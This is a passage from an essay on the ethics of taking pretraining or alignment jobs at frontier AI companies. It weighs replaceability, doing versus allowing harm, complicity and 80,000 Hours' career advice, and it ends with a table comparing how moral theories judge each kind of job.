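Now suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stays at home. One bandit staying at home no longer saves the villagers any beans, and Glover accepts that joining in then has no direct effect. He doesn't think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a full description of what the bandit does has to include the man waiting outside. If everyone with a willing replacement joined in, the result would be the same as if their replacements had.

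He thinks indirect effects are a better reason for a scientist to turn down weapons research. If the scientist takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of the field. If he refuses on principle, he can slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. He can also look for more useful work, which a rival who doesn't care about usefulness probably wouldn't do.

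Glover warns that these effects don't always favour refusing. A scientist with little standing, a large family and almost no other prospects might reasonably accept, and George's situation is close to that. A well-known AI researcher with five offers is in a very different position, because her refusal would attract attention and she could probably do useful work elsewhere.

### Ways of causing harm

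Many philosophers think it matters how a person is connected to a harm, as well as how much harm there is. On this view, the answer is different for a pretraining engineer than for an alignment researcher at the same company.

**Doing and allowing.** Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The engineer who takes the job helps build the dangerous system. If she declines and a more eager replacement does more damage, she has only allowed it, so this distinction counts against taking the job even if such a replacement exists. The alignment researcher spends most of her time preventing harm, and if she declined, she would allow harm she could have prevented. But she may also do some harm, because a more reliable model sells better and the revenue helps fund the next one.

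Glover doubts that the distinction matters. If a soldier would otherwise shoot the same captive, it is hard to see why it is so much worse for Jim to do it. The classic examples also involve certain deaths, whereas an engineer adds only a little to a risk, and other people have to make bad decisions before anyone dies.

**Means and side effects.** A surgeon who kills one patient to give five others his organs uses the patient's death as a means. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory knows that some people living nearby will die, but their deaths are a side effect, because they don't help him destroy the factory. Many people condemn the surgeon but think the pilot's action can be justified if it prevents enough harm. Neither employee needs anybody to suffer. The engineer does need to speed up AI, because the company pays her to, but the resulting danger is a side effect. Both jobs are therefore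 easier to justify by this distinction than by the one between doing and allowing harm.

An alignment researcher might hold back a fix for a faulty agent because she hopes an accident will frighten governments into action. She would then be using the victims as a means, which counts against this strategy even if she expects the accident to save many more people later.

**Complicity.** People can share in a group's wrong even if the group didn't need them. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the example of the bomber crews who attacked Dresden in 1945. There were so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference, but Kutz argues that each airman was accountable because he intentionally took part. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) gives the everyday example of someone who takes a shortcut across a lawn. She seems to contribute to ruining it, though the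 grass would look the same without her footsteps.

A person can be complicit in harm even if someone else would have taken her job. If a company is wrongly gambling with people's lives, a pretraining engineer there takes part in the gamble, however many people wanted her job. An alignment researcher's complicity depends on her team's purpose. If the team exists to get the next model ready for sale, she takes part too, though less directly. If she develops monitoring methods that every company can use, she is much less involved.

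Complicity also explains what seems to be missing from the replaceability argument. A reply to MacAskill from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a man who said he had worked on Wall Street for more than 30 years. He asked how much everyone who worked in mortgage securitisation would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." If they were all replaceable, each could say he had made almost no difference, and nobody would be responsible for the financial crisis. Kagan (2011) describes cases with this structure as a problem even for consequentialists.

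But people are complicit only if they take part in a wrong. So someone who thinks a careful frontier AI company makes the world safer can accept Kutz's argument and still work there.

### The 80,000 Hours position

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (first published in June 2017) is more cautious than MacAskill's paper, although MacAskill helped to write both. It generally advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even if the benefits seem larger, but makes exceptions for extreme cases such as Schindler's. It also accepts that every job does some harm.

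One reason for caution is that people tend to overestimate the good they will do. If someone compares many jobs, the one that looks best is likely to be one she has been too optimistic about. Suppose she estimates a job's benefits at 100 units, similar jobs average 20, and she trusts the estimate and the average equally. Her best guess should then be 60. If the job also does 70 units of harm, this correction changes its net effect from 30 units of good to 10 units of harm. 80,000 Hours also suspects, less confidently, that there are more ways for a plan to go badly wrong than to go unexpectedly well.

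People are especially likely to deceive themselves when they stand to gain money, influence or status, and a frontier company offers all three. 80,000 Hours adds that many people who did harm for the greater good turned out to be disastrously wrong, so it rules out some actions almost entirely, including committing fraud to donate the proceeds. That example became prominent after US prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised to give away most of his fortune.

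Moral uncertainty is another reason to be wary of taking a harmful job in order to do more good. In a survey of 931 philosophers, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 25.9% towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. Most of the others favoured virtue ethics or gave another answer. Anyone who feels certain that only results matter therefore disagrees with most of these experts. Keeping to widely shared rules also has practical benefits, because people with other moral views may refuse to work with someone who ignores those views.

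Glover considers the related objection that his view would do great damage if everybody adopted it, because people reason badly and favour themselves. He answers that someone can consistently hold a moral view that occasionally tells her to act on it in secret. 80,000 Hours can't rely on this answer, because it publishes advice for anyone to read. A simpler rule that many people follow reasonably well may do more good than a subtle one they misuse.

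From its reading of the philosophical literature, 80,000 Hours also roughly estimates that many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large. Strong consequentialists might accept a ratio of 10, while strong deontologists might require more than 1,000. Benefits two to five times as large as the harm may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. If the ratio is below about 100, 80,000 Hours also considers whether the people who lose out have consented and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

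In the earlier example with a slightly less productive replacement, the pretraining engineer did three times as much good as harm, and the harm was a side effect. But the people who face the extra risk from AI have not agreed to it, so by this procedure she should probably decline the job. An alignment researcher whose work lowers the risk for everyone doesn't need their consent, because she makes nobody worse off. An alignment researcher whose work mostly helps the company release stronger models fails the same test as the engineer.

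In its review of frontier companies, 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes is harmful overall, even if somebody else would otherwise do it. It is wary of plans to do harm now and good later, but thinks it would be too dogmatic to rule them out entirely.

### Refusal as a signal

Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks the culture of AI research would benefit if all conscientious people refused capabilities work until there was a better plan for alignment. Each one who takes such a job reduces that benefit.

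Refusals could add up through Glover's idea of a spiral, in which one refusal leads to others. Suppose each refusal leads to an average of 0.2 more. One refusal then produces 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 in total, including itself. If replacements do 80% of the work the refusers would have done, the industry loses a quarter of one person's output. If each refusal led to 0.9 more, the total would be ten, and the industry would lose the work of two people. Nobody has measured these numbers, and a refusal can persuade others only if they hear about it.

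The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the US atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. He told colleagues only that he was worried about his wife, so his departure signalled no objection to the project at the time. The project tested a bomb seven months later. But leaving later gave him unusual credibility as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

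The main reply, from Halberstadt, is that refusing the work leaves it to people who worry less. Suppose a company wants ten pretraining engineers and has 20 good applicants, half of whom are worried about AI. If the worried applicants withdraw, the company still fills every job, and nobody on the new team is likely to object when a manager wants to skip a safety test. But if only 14 applicants are good enough and ten of them withdraw, the company can fill only four of the jobs.

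People who turn down these jobs also give up the influence on employers that Expert 8 values. Expert 4 would favour taking a very senior capabilities role to lobby for safety, but not a junior one. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that influencing a company's culture is a possible bonus but probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

Taking the job may also be unfair to people who refuse it. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip an election, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Taking the job is more like no longer helping to push the car, because it makes other people's refusals less effective. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover, adds that some people would object to unfairness even if it burdened no one.

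### Where moral theories agree

The table assumes that the company's work increases the danger from AI overall, and that the applicant has no strong personal commitment either way.

| Job | If only results matter | If doing harm is worse than allowing it | If taking part is wrong in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with no replacement and modest benefits | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pretraining, with a keener replacement | Accept, unless indirect effects or a better job count against it | Probably refuse | Refuse |
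| Alignment research that lowers the overall risk | Accept, unless another job does more good | Accept | Depends on the team's purpose |
| Alignment research that mainly helps sell stronger models | Refuse, unless a replacement would do as much harm | Probably refuse | Refuse |

The theories agree about the pretraining job that nobody else would do, and they mostly agree about alignment research that lowers the overall risk. They disagree most about the pretraining job that would otherwise go to someone keener, as in George's case. The case for accepting that job depends on judging actions by their results and on the replacement really being keener, which an applicant can seldom check. Integrity could change any of these answers. For example, someone who has promised herself never to work on frontier models has a reason to refuse that a colleague who made no such promise doesn't have.

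Expert 5 thinks publishing capabilities advances is unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being". That conclusion depends on Expert 5's factual claim that nobody has a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world. People who reject that claim could accept the same moral theories and still take a job advancing capabilities.

An applicant can avoid most of this dispute if she can find another job that does nearly as much good without speeding up AI. A strict consequentialist might still slightly prefer the pretraining job, but would usually do better to choose the alternative after allowing for overconfidence and the chance that another moral theory is right.
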